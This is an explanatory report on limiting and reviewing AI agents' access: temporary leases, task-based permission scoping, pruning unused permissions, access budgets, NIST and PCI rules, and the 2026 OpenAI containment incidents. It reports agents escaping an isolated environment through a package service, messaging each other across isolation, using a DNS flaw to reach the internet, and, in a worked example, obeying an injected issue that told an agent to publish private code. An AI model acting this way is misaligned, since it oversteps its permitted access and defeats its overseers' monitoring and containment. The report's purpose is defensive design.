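Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It wrote that switching to the early version was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment suggests that few people check that carefully for long. For low-risk requests, an automated reviewer is therefore probably better than the human approval companies get in practice.

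The approving agent's permissions matter as much as its accuracy. If its credentials can assign any role, anyone who misleads it can obtain any role. A company can instead have the agent return only a yes or no, and let ordinary software make the change from a fixed list of narrow roles. Auto mode has a comparable limit in its "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A list of hard denies for access requests would obviously include administrator roles and the right to approve other requests.

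## Can access be granted for one task and then withdrawn?

A mistaken approval does less harm if the access ends before anyone misuses it. Companies can grant access for a limited time, work out which permissions each task needs, or automatically remove permissions that an account has stopped using. A proposal from October 2026 would also charge agents for every minute they hold extra access.

### Temporary access on request

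With temporary access, the finance agent in the invoice example starts with no permission to read invoices. When it needs them for a task, it asks a credential issuer, a program that hands out short-lived tokens. The issuer applies a rule or asks a person, then returns a token that names the bucket, the operation and an expiry time. The storage system refuses the token after that time. Cloud Security Alliance's *The DevOps Guide to Applying the Principle of Least Privilege in AWS* calls this just-in-time access and recommends it for people and software.

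If an agent needs invoices for one hour a month and its access is withdrawn after each use, it holds that access for 12 hours a year, compared with 8,760 under standing access. This protects well against someone who finds an old token. It helps less against a malicious instruction in a document, because the agent can follow the instruction and request access again.

A time limit also doesn't narrow access, and an hour as administrator is long enough to delete a database. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for elastic least privilege describes a coding agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of personal token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the token's owner can open. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools. GitHub can also issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only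 for named repositories and permissions, but someone still has to choose which ones.

Temporary access also increases the number of requests. The finance agent now makes 12 a year instead of one, and a coding agent might make dozens a day. If people have to answer them all, they will probably stop reading them, as the testers of Claude Code's prompts did. A rule that approves them automatically will also approve a request prompted by a malicious document. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several actions while its conditions hold, so that people are asked only about real expansions of access. They also suggest approving access in stages. The agent first gets just enough access to investigate and choose a plan, then requests whatever else the plan needs.

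Withdrawing access doesn't cancel work that has already started. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that orders an item and gets no reply before the request times out. Withdrawing the agent's access at that point stops it from trying again, but the first order may have gone through, so someone has to ask the supplier.

### Working out permissions from the task

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read the text and decide which permissions to issue before the agent begins.

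Noyan tested this idea in September 2026 in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The system grants a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is a fixed limit on the permissions each department's agents may ever have. The second is a classifier that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The third is a short list of rules that forbids certain combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

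The test used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it required. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large is a small language model that a company can run on its own machines, and the training took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip. For comparison, Noyan tested a simple method based on word frequencies and Claude Haiku 4.5, which got the list of permissions and six examples.

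RoBERTa-large and Haiku gave each permission a confidence score, and riskier permissions needed a higher score. The table shows how often each method got a task wrong at its main setting. One task can count in both columns.

| Classifier | Tasks with a permission they didn't need | Tasks without a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
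| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using such a system to block access. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to average at least 0.90 across the permissions. No setting met both. The strictest version of RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27 percent of tasks without a permission they needed. The most permissive version of Haiku left only 10 percent without one, but its precision was 0.697. These rates are rough because there were only 100 test tasks. The 21 percent in the table could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 30 percent.

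The security gain was still large. Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions one to three points for risk, for a total of 31. The department limits alone removed 27.9 percent of those points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 percent. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit because it starts from agents that hold every permission and counts the removal of a needed permission as a gain. Even compared with agents that already had department limits, though, the classifier removed 78 percent of the remaining points. By the same measure, only about a ninth of the access it left in place was unnecessary.

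An agent that lacks a permission it needs either fails or asks for it. If agents ask, about a fifth of tasks lead to the kind of request the system was meant to avoid, and whoever answers may simply say yes. A company could let the agent keep its usual access and log the tasks for which the classifier would have granted less. No task would then fail for lack of permission, but nothing would stop an agent from misusing the extra access.

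### What task-based scoping still lacks

Noyan considers the system potentially deployable but lists several gaps. The most immediate is that the permissions are too coarse. A single permission to read the database accounted for 34 percent of the risk-weighted excess, because it covers both harmless and confidential records. A better classifier couldn't fix this, since there is no narrower permission to grant. The company would have to split the permission by how sensitive the data is.

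All 600 tasks were also legitimate, so the test didn't cover attacks. Noyan expects that an attacker who can influence the task description could get the classifier to grant more access. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle tasks from other departments.

The rules against combining certain permissions need more work as well. The RoBERTa-large classifier never granted a forbidden pair, so the rules had nothing to remove. Noyan then took out the classifier and applied the rules to each department's full set of permissions. In three departments, the rules cut risk-weighted access by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Noyan recommends, but hasn't built, a system that waits until an agent tries to use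 the second permission, which would have let those 56 tasks continue.

A task may also have more than one correct set of permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent preparing a report can either process approved records itself or send a larger set of records to an outside service for analysis. The second plan may require every permission it includes, even though the first requires fewer. Noyan's labels give one minimum set per task, so the test can't show whether an agent would choose a plan that stays within that set.

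### Removing what goes unused

Unused permissions can be removed automatically, so nobody has to predict what access will be needed. Netflix did this for ordinary software on AWS years before companies had AI agents, using a program called Repokid. Travis McPeak, one of its developers, described the process to Farrow in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (2018). Each new application gets its own role with a default set of mostly harmless permissions. AWS records which permissions the application uses, and after a set period Repokid rewrites the role to remove the unused ones.

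A developer who needs a permission back talks briefly with the security team, which adds it without a long review. McPeak reasons that the application will either use the permission or lose it again. An application that nobody uses any more eventually loses all its permissions. This addresses the worry about extra requests better than most schemes do, because permissions that were granted too generously are removed when they go unused.

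According to the documentation for Netflix's Repokid, the program by default leaves roles alone until they are 90 days old. Staff can schedule a removal in advance, normally by seven days, and restore an earlier version of the role if something breaks. The delay protects working software, but an agent with far too broad a role in January may keep it until April.

The method fails for permissions that an application rarely needs, such as the accountant's January ledger access. Netflix excluded such applications and reviewed them by hand, which was practical because there were few of them. Agents may cause this problem more often, since they might need a permission in May that they didn't need in March. Logs can also be incomplete. Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021) warns that AWS leaves many actions unlogged, so a policy built from its logs may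 omit vital permissions.

Repokid's standard method is also fairly coarse. It removes permissions only for AWS services that a role hasn't used, so an application that reads files from storage may keep permission to delete them. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a finer tool. In its example, an instructor lets teaching assistants read anything in a class's storage, then holds practice sessions. The tool reads the log and narrows the permission to files in the autumn folder. It doesn't limit the assistants to the exact files they opened, because they will need to open the next assignment.

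The tool took under five seconds per policy on real AWS roles. The new policies allowed 99 percent fewer actions in the best case, and they still permitted requests that the researchers had held back from the tool. AWS now offers customers reports of unused access through IAM Access Analyzer.

D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the logs contain no malicious requests. This is a bigger assumption for agents than for teaching assistants. If an agent switches to a powerful tool after an error, as many did in the tests by Yang and colleagues, a log would record that as normal use, and automatic removal would leave the powerful permission in place. An attacker who gets an agent to use an old permission once would also keep that permission in place.

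### Charging for access

Expiry dates and automatic removal apply to each permission separately, so neither stops an agent from holding a dangerous combination of permissions for a few hours. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and list limiting accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems.

Elastic least privilege is an attempt at such a limit. Parkinson and colleagues give each agent five things:

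- **Baseline:** a small set of permissions that the agent always holds, free of charge.
- **Envelope:** everything the agent may obtain temporarily without its owner changing the policy.
- **Ceiling:** operations and combinations that the company's security team forbids outright.
- **Lease:** a time limit on each permission beyond the baseline.
- **Budget:** a stock of points that the agent spends for every minute it holds extra permissions, and that refills over time.

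The credential issuer enforces all of this outside the model. It also reports the cost of each possible action and of unused permissions to the agent, so the agent can choose a lower-cost plan or return a permission early.

The price depends first on what a permission allows. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, where administering means changing settings or deciding who may do what. More powerful permissions also expire sooner. In the suggested setting, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes, a write permission for 20 and an administrative one for less than seven.

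The price then rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The cost per minute is

cost = total weight of extra permissions × 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ (phi) is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent would hold, counting what it is requesting. Parkinson and colleagues take the combination from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. If the agent would hold one of these, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1/(2/3), or 1.5. If it would hold two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 1/(1/3), or 3. With all three, φ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses such requests before applying it.

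| Properties held | Multiplier | Read, per minute | Write, per minute | Administer, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All three | Refused | – | – | – |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent holds beyond its baseline, not just to the newest permission. Suppose an agent that reads messages from strangers has two extra read permissions, which together use 3 points a minute. If it adds a third that opens private data, the multiplier doubles and the total rises to 9. Collecting a combination through small requests therefore saves no points compared with asking for it all at once.

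Repeated requests also use more points. In the paper's example, each earlier request adds as much as 25 percent of the basic number of points to the next one, and this extra amount halves every 30 minutes. Refused requests count too, so an agent stuck in a loop soon runs out of points.

### A build fix and an attack

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent's user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues on the two public repositories. Strangers can write these issues, so the agent starts with one of the three properties. Its budget holds 600 points and refills at 5 points a minute.

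The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the public repository. The agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 points at 1.5 points a minute. It then requests write access. This would give it a second property, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 points a minute, and the surcharge for a second request raises the rate to about 14. The agent returns both permissions six minutes later, and the whole task uses 93 points.

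Parkinson and colleagues compare this with requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes, which would total 240 points. Requesting both at the start but returning them after 12 minutes would total 144. About two thirds of the saving therefore comes from returning the permissions early, and the rest from reading before writing.

In the second task, the agent summarises issues on the other public repository, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. Every minute, the agent requests read access to one private repository. Each request is within its envelope, so the issuer grants the first eight, while the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 points a minute. When the agent tries to open a pull request, which would publish the code, the issuer refuses because this would complete the forbidden combination.

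The ninth repository would exceed the remaining budget, so the issuer asks the owner for approval and adds the next 21 requests to the same message. The owner sees a single request to open 22 private repositories for a summary of public issues, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. The budget runs out shortly afterwards, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had opened, after holding each one for 11 to 18 minutes.

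The ceiling provided most of the protection here, because a program can copy a repository in seconds and the agent could have read all eight long before the budget ran out. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but doesn't limit the harm. They advise companies to forbid any access whose misuse they couldn't undo, or to require approval for each use.

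Nobody has tested the model with a real agent. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make its behaviour visible and produced the timeline with a short simulation. They don't know whether agents would respond to prices. Privilege labels had a limited effect in the rerun of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, but the agent could ignore them without penalty, whereas an enforced budget would eventually stop the agent.

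### What a lease can't undo

An agent may still remember what it read after a lease ends, so the elastic model keeps counting a property for the rest of the session. In the worked example, the agent tries again to publish 15 minutes after losing access to the private repositories, and the issuer refuses again. Only a new task from the owner can start a new session and reset the count, and any agents that the agent starts inherit its count.

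This rule also blocks legitimate work. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public repository needs an exception from the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the code and passes it to a separate session. The rule assumes that the company discards the agent's memory and saved files. If the agent has written a summary to a shared folder, an unrelated agent can read it later without the issuer connecting the two.

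The issuer can count only the access it grants. If an agent finds a key on a shared drive, or a tool has its own stored credentials, the issuer won't count their use. Parkinson and colleagues call the assumption that all access goes through the issuer their most demanding one. Tokens that the issuer does grant may also be a problem. GitHub's last an hour, so a 20-minute lease would need a way to cancel them early.

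An attacker can also use up the agent's budget on purpose. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget has enough points for ten minutes of the requested access. After the attack, the agent would have to wait at least 24 minutes to build up the 120 points it needs to fix another build, unless the owner approved extra. The attack delays work without leaking anything, but a team whose agent keeps stopping will probably ask for a bigger budget.

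If an agent leases the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that go unused. Adding permissions to the baseline reduces the number of requests, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a series of sensible additions could bring permission creep back.

### Earlier budgets for people

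The idea of granting access up to a set level of risk dates back to at least 2004, when JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, criticised the way the military classifies secrets. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) explains that the panel wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then share information up to that level. Trying to reduce the risk to zero would stop all operations.

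The panel also wanted to judge the risk of each transaction instead of each document. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the panel's example that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. The panel proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Riskier kinds of access would require more tokens.

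*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) adds budgets to ordinary roles. Employees pay for every use of a permission from a budget that expires at the end of each period. They can also buy access outside their role at a higher price, which is infinite for forbidden combinations. In one example, an intern with 200 points a week pays 35 points for access that would cost 7 points for a member of the right role.

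The proposal to put a price on overriding access refusals responds to the harm that narrow access does in hospitals, where a doctor who can't open a record may be unable to treat the patient. In a study of eight Norwegian hospitals that allowed overrides, staff used them for 17 percent of all the records they opened, and over one month they used them at least once on 54 percent of active records. There were so many exceptions that checking for misuse became impractical. A price would keep the override available while discouraging casual use.

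Salim and colleagues' model charges for each use, and the price can depend on the number of records. If a leaked record costs the hospital 2 points, a query for up to 10 records costs 20 points and a query for up to 100 costs 200. The elastic model charges for time instead, so spending a minute reading one customer's record costs the same as spending it copying the whole database. A company that adopted the elastic model would still need quotas on how much an agent can read.

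### Who sets the prices?

Salim and colleagues also did not test their model. They worried that employees might avoid access they needed or spend their whole budget before the period ended, and that administrators would have to price every task. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* adds that earlier research had focused on how to introduce budgets and hardly considered how large they should be.

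Agents avoid some of these problems. They can compare prices before every step without getting tired, and if their budget refills continuously, they have no deadline for spending it. But employees also had a reason to save points, because running out might lead to an audit. Agents don't fear audits, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

Parkinson and colleagues argue that the order of the point values matters more than the exact numbers, and that platforms already supply an order. GitHub ranks its roles from Read to Admin, and AWS sorts every action into one of five classes. A company could then replay records of past tasks and attacks, adjusting the numbers until ordinary work rarely needed the owner's involvement and attacks quickly ran out of points.

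This answer is reasonable for operations but weaker for data. The weights don't reflect how confidential a file is, and the multiplier depends only on whether the data is labelled sensitive. If a company gives that label to both the payroll and a draft press release, reading either one counts the same. Someone also has to apply the labels, and a tool wrongly labelled as unable to send data outside would let an agent assemble the forbidden combination, whatever the weights.

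A company could adopt the ceiling and the leases without the prices. The ceiling still depends on correct labels, but it stopped the publication in the worked example and would have done so with any budget.

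## What do AI labs, companies and standards require today?

Organisations can largely decide how closely to check a routine request to widen an AI agent's access. The US government's main catalogue of security controls requires someone to approve each new account, but lets the organisation set the rules for changing an existing one. The payment-card industry makes companies review employees' access every six months, but lets them choose how often to review software accounts, which many agents use. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published more specific rules or advice for some kinds of access.

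### NIST's rules for accounts

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must apply to their systems and that many other organisations follow by choice. Many of the controls have blanks where the organisation fills in who must approve something or how often someone must check it.

The account management control requires every request to create an account to have approval from people or roles that the organisation names. Changes to an account must follow the organisation's own policy, procedures and criteria. For example, if a federal agency gives an AI agent its own account with access to one folder, somebody has to approve the account. If a team later asks for the agent to read a shared drive, the agency's policy determines whether anyone examines the request, and a policy of granting such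 requests automatically could satisfy the control.

The agency does have to set conditions for joining groups and roles, and specify what each account may do. NIST says that requests for administrator privileges receive extra scrutiny from people such as the system's owner or a senior security officer. In the invented company, though, the request that led to an administrator account was to join a wiki group, so it probably wouldn't have received that scrutiny.

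NIST describes two kinds of periodic review, both at intervals the organisation chooses. An account review checks that accounts comply with the organisation's own rules. A privilege review checks whether particular roles or groups of users still need their privileges, and the organisation then removes any they don't need. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, lists the privilege review only for systems where a breach could do moderate or severe harm, but lists account management for low-impact systems as well. Nobody may therefore ever check whether an agent on a low-impact system still needs its access, which matters if that system holds a key to a more sensitive one.

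Some events should also prompt a check between reviews. The organisation has to notify whoever manages an account when nobody needs it any more, when its user leaves or transfers, or when an individual's use of the system or need for information changes. For employees, personnel records can provide much of this information. Those records won't show that an agent has moved from reading reports to fixing servers, so somebody on the agent's team would have to report it.

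### How NIST's controls apply to agents and quotas

NIST's account controls apply to AI agents, though they don't mention them by name. NIST lists service accounts as an account type, and its least privilege control and glossary entry also cover processes that act for users.

Another control would help when an agent uses its own broad access to answer questions from all staff. It lets an organisation list software that must not run with higher privileges than the person using it. NIST warns that such software may otherwise indirectly give people more privileges than the organisation assigned to them. For example, a trainee could get answers drawn from the board's documents. The control applies only to listed software, so someone has to realise that the agent belongs on the list.

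Separation of duties requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should perform and to set their access accordingly. For example, the staff who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records. NIST notes that one person's conflicting duties may be spread over several systems, and tells organisations to consider those systems together. This is the closest these controls come to addressing access grants that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. But it wouldn't necessarily catch an agent that writes the evidence for its own access request, because that agent has no approval duty to separate from its other work.

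Organisations can also require two authorised individuals to approve a sensitive command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder, and warns them to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response. On a plain reading, an AI agent couldn't be one of the two approvers, since NIST specifies individuals.

The catalogue covers quotas in a different part, on keeping systems available. Organisations can use them to limit how much of a resource one user or process can take, and the catalogue also lists disk quotas among the defences against attacks that overload a system. These controls don't require anyone to assess what an account could do with more capacity. An agency could therefore let an agent read medical records faster and still comply, as long as other users could get their work done.

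### Payment cards: six months for people, a risk analysis for software

Companies that handle payment-card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), usually under contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4 has one rule for reviewing user accounts and another for reviewing accounts used by software. The compliance service Securitm reproduces the first rule, and the second appears in Cloudaware's *All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*.

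| | User accounts | Application and system accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every six months | At an interval the company sets in a risk analysis |
| What the reviewer checks | Whether access fits the person's job | Whether access fits the function the software performs |
| What follows | The company deals with inappropriate access, and management acknowledges that access remains appropriate | The same |

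According to myctrl.tools, the six-month rule was a best practice until 31 March 2025 and has been mandatory since. It covers outside suppliers' accounts and the accounts people use to reach other companies' cloud services.

The risk analysis must identify what the company is protecting, the threats to it, and what makes those threats more likely or more harmful, and then justify the chosen interval. The company must check at least every 12 months that the analysis is still valid, according to Securitm. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, describes this as flexibility to set a frequency that suits a company's own risks. That makes sense for software accounts in general, since a program that has done the same thing for ten years needs less attention than one that changes every month.

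The flexibility works badly if the company did its risk analysis before it started using the agent. Suppose a company chose yearly reviews for its service accounts when all the accounts ran fixed programs. It finishes the account review and the risk analysis in January. In February a team starts running an agent under one of the accounts, and the account gains a new grant every two weeks. The account will have gained about 24 grants by its next review the following January, and the company will have met both deadlines.

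If the agent instead uses an employee's account, the six-month limit applies, but the reviewer compares the access with the employee's job, which may justify far more access than the agent's task does. In both cases, the reviews cover accounts and their privileges, so a reviewer would have no particular reason to check whether a quota had been raised.

Outside assessors check whether companies follow the rule for software accounts. WithPCI, a guide to the standard, explains that they read the risk analysis, interview the responsible staff and examine the documented results of past reviews. It says the reviews are meant to find excessive rights left over after a system's function changes, a situation that fits many agents. But assessors mainly check that the reviews took place as the standard requires, and a reviewer who confirmed every line without reading it could leave much the same paperwork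 as a careful one.

### Amazon's peer review and Microsoft's advice

Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems after a misconfigured role led to an interruption of AWS Cost Explorer. Its public statement mentions the rule in a single sentence and doesn't explain what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer approves the grant of access, one approval could cover months of an agent's work. A reviewer who checked each session would at least learn what the agent was supposed to do, and one who checked each change could see a deletion command before it ran.

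The rule's scope also depends on what Amazon counts as production. In the invented company, the build pipeline wasn't a live system, but anyone who could edit it could change the programs that ran on live systems. A peer review limited to direct access to live systems would not cover this indirect access.

Microsoft's July 2026 post covers more of an agent's lifecycle, from onboarding checks to shutdown. In it, Microsoft advises companies to design roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or the organisation chart. Each role should specify where the agent may work, which data it may use there, and whether it may read, write, export or administer. A request for "access to the project drive" specifies only where the agent may work.

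Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's identity permanent and giving the agent a stronger role only while a particular workflow needs one. Permanent identities make the logs easier to follow. The logs should record the role the agent used, the person it acted for and an identifier that connects its actions across systems. Otherwise, investigators may know which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

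Microsoft also wants each system to check the agent's role and permissions on every call, even when another program in the chain has already done so. If a system relies on the previous program's check, an agent that gets past that check gets past the system too.

Unlike the account controls in NIST's catalogue, Microsoft's post explicitly warns about what an agent can do by combining several roles that are each reasonable on their own. Microsoft therefore recommends tools that analyse all of an agent's permissions together, regular access reviews, and the removal of stale permissions.

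All of this is advice, and some of it is vague about routine requests. Microsoft doesn't specify how often "regular" reviews should happen. It calls for mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially, but a team that asks for one more folder would probably not consider that a material change, even if the folder contains a key to the production database. The post has no advice about quotas. Microsoft does suggest that companies list their agents' identities, remove broad roles and set up complete logs within 30 to 90 days, before they expand their deployments.

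### How an internal service gave OpenAI's agents a way out

OpenAI changed its rules for internal agents several times in 2026, mostly after agents reached things they weren't supposed to. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's process for assessing severe risks to models it had released to outsiders. The framework covered internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

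In July, OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how they were helped by Artifactory, an ordinary service that OpenAI used to bring in software packages. The agents could write files to it during a cybersecurity test. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

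Software developers need packages all the time, so access to a package service is easy to justify. The danger came from what else the agents could do with that access, as with the shared folder that connects a helpdesk agent to a finance agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the company's response in August. OpenAI had stopped its most capable (frontier) models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume, and some needed changes first. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges, and designed its network controls so that no single failure would let an agent reach the internet. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

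OpenAI's check of each workload is the closest thing in its published practice to a security review of individual access. But the company did the check to restore access after an incident, and the post doesn't establish a similar one for access added later.

The August post also relies heavily on monitoring. Software looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and sends suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Few companies with ordinary business agents are likely to pay that much extra.

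### The September pause and the new rules

The improvements didn't stop an agent in training from finding a flaw on 20 September in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and using it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours later, which exceeded the 30-minute limit in the August post, if that limit applied to this alert.

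OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It was the company's second such pause (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI said it was still working towards that goal.

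In October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A list of the agents' permissions would presumably have shown none of these.

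OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules for models from training to release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in an isolated environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Real work, outside the isolated environment | The model's own training, automatic filters and monitoring |
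| Public release | Wide use by people and organisations | The model's own training, automatic filters and later investigation |

At OpenAI, a model's reach widens most when staff start using it. According to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this step a big change in risk. Before taking it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easy the model's behaviour is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees who use Codex generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

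OpenAI also built a central control for stopping research work. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and does so automatically if the control itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act. 日本時事新聞 doesn't break down the two and a half hours in September, so it's hard to judge how much time a faster switch would have saved.

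These reviews decide whether a model may enter a stage, but routine requests usually come later, such as when an employee wants to connect an approved model to another database or run 500 copies instead of five. The Japanese account mentions no separate review of such requests for access or computing power. OpenAI does give scale as one reason for controlling research strictly, because researchers sometimes use far larger arrangements than customers do, such as 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem. Monitoring covers all staff use of frontier models and might catch an agent misusing access or computing power that nobody had reviewed, but only after the misuse had begun.

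### What companies do in practice

Many companies are loosening their checks on AI. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That figure could include organisations that dropped the approval requirement for only a few kinds of action. About three in ten respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

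Eighty-four percent of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35 percent must therefore have claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. Seventy percent had removed some human approvals, and 51 percent lacked a complete record of what their agents do. Those shares add up to 121 percent, so at least 21 percent of respondents must be in both groups, and the true overlap could be much larger.

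Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had opened data it shouldn't have or started an unapproved action. The incident figures depend on what respondents noticed, and organisations without complete records presumably missed some cases.

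Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name just two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Others may also define their agents' permissions without counting this among their top two. Still, the ranking suggests that few rely on it as a main protection, even though NIST's least privilege control and Microsoft's advice are both based on it.

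Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems, blames the difficulty of working out in advance what a new agent needs. Nobody wants to disrupt an agent that has become useful, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He thinks the business leader who approved the agent should answer for what it does, and the head of security should answer for its access and how quickly the company can stop it. He says financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does, but most boards don't ask who that is before an agent goes live.
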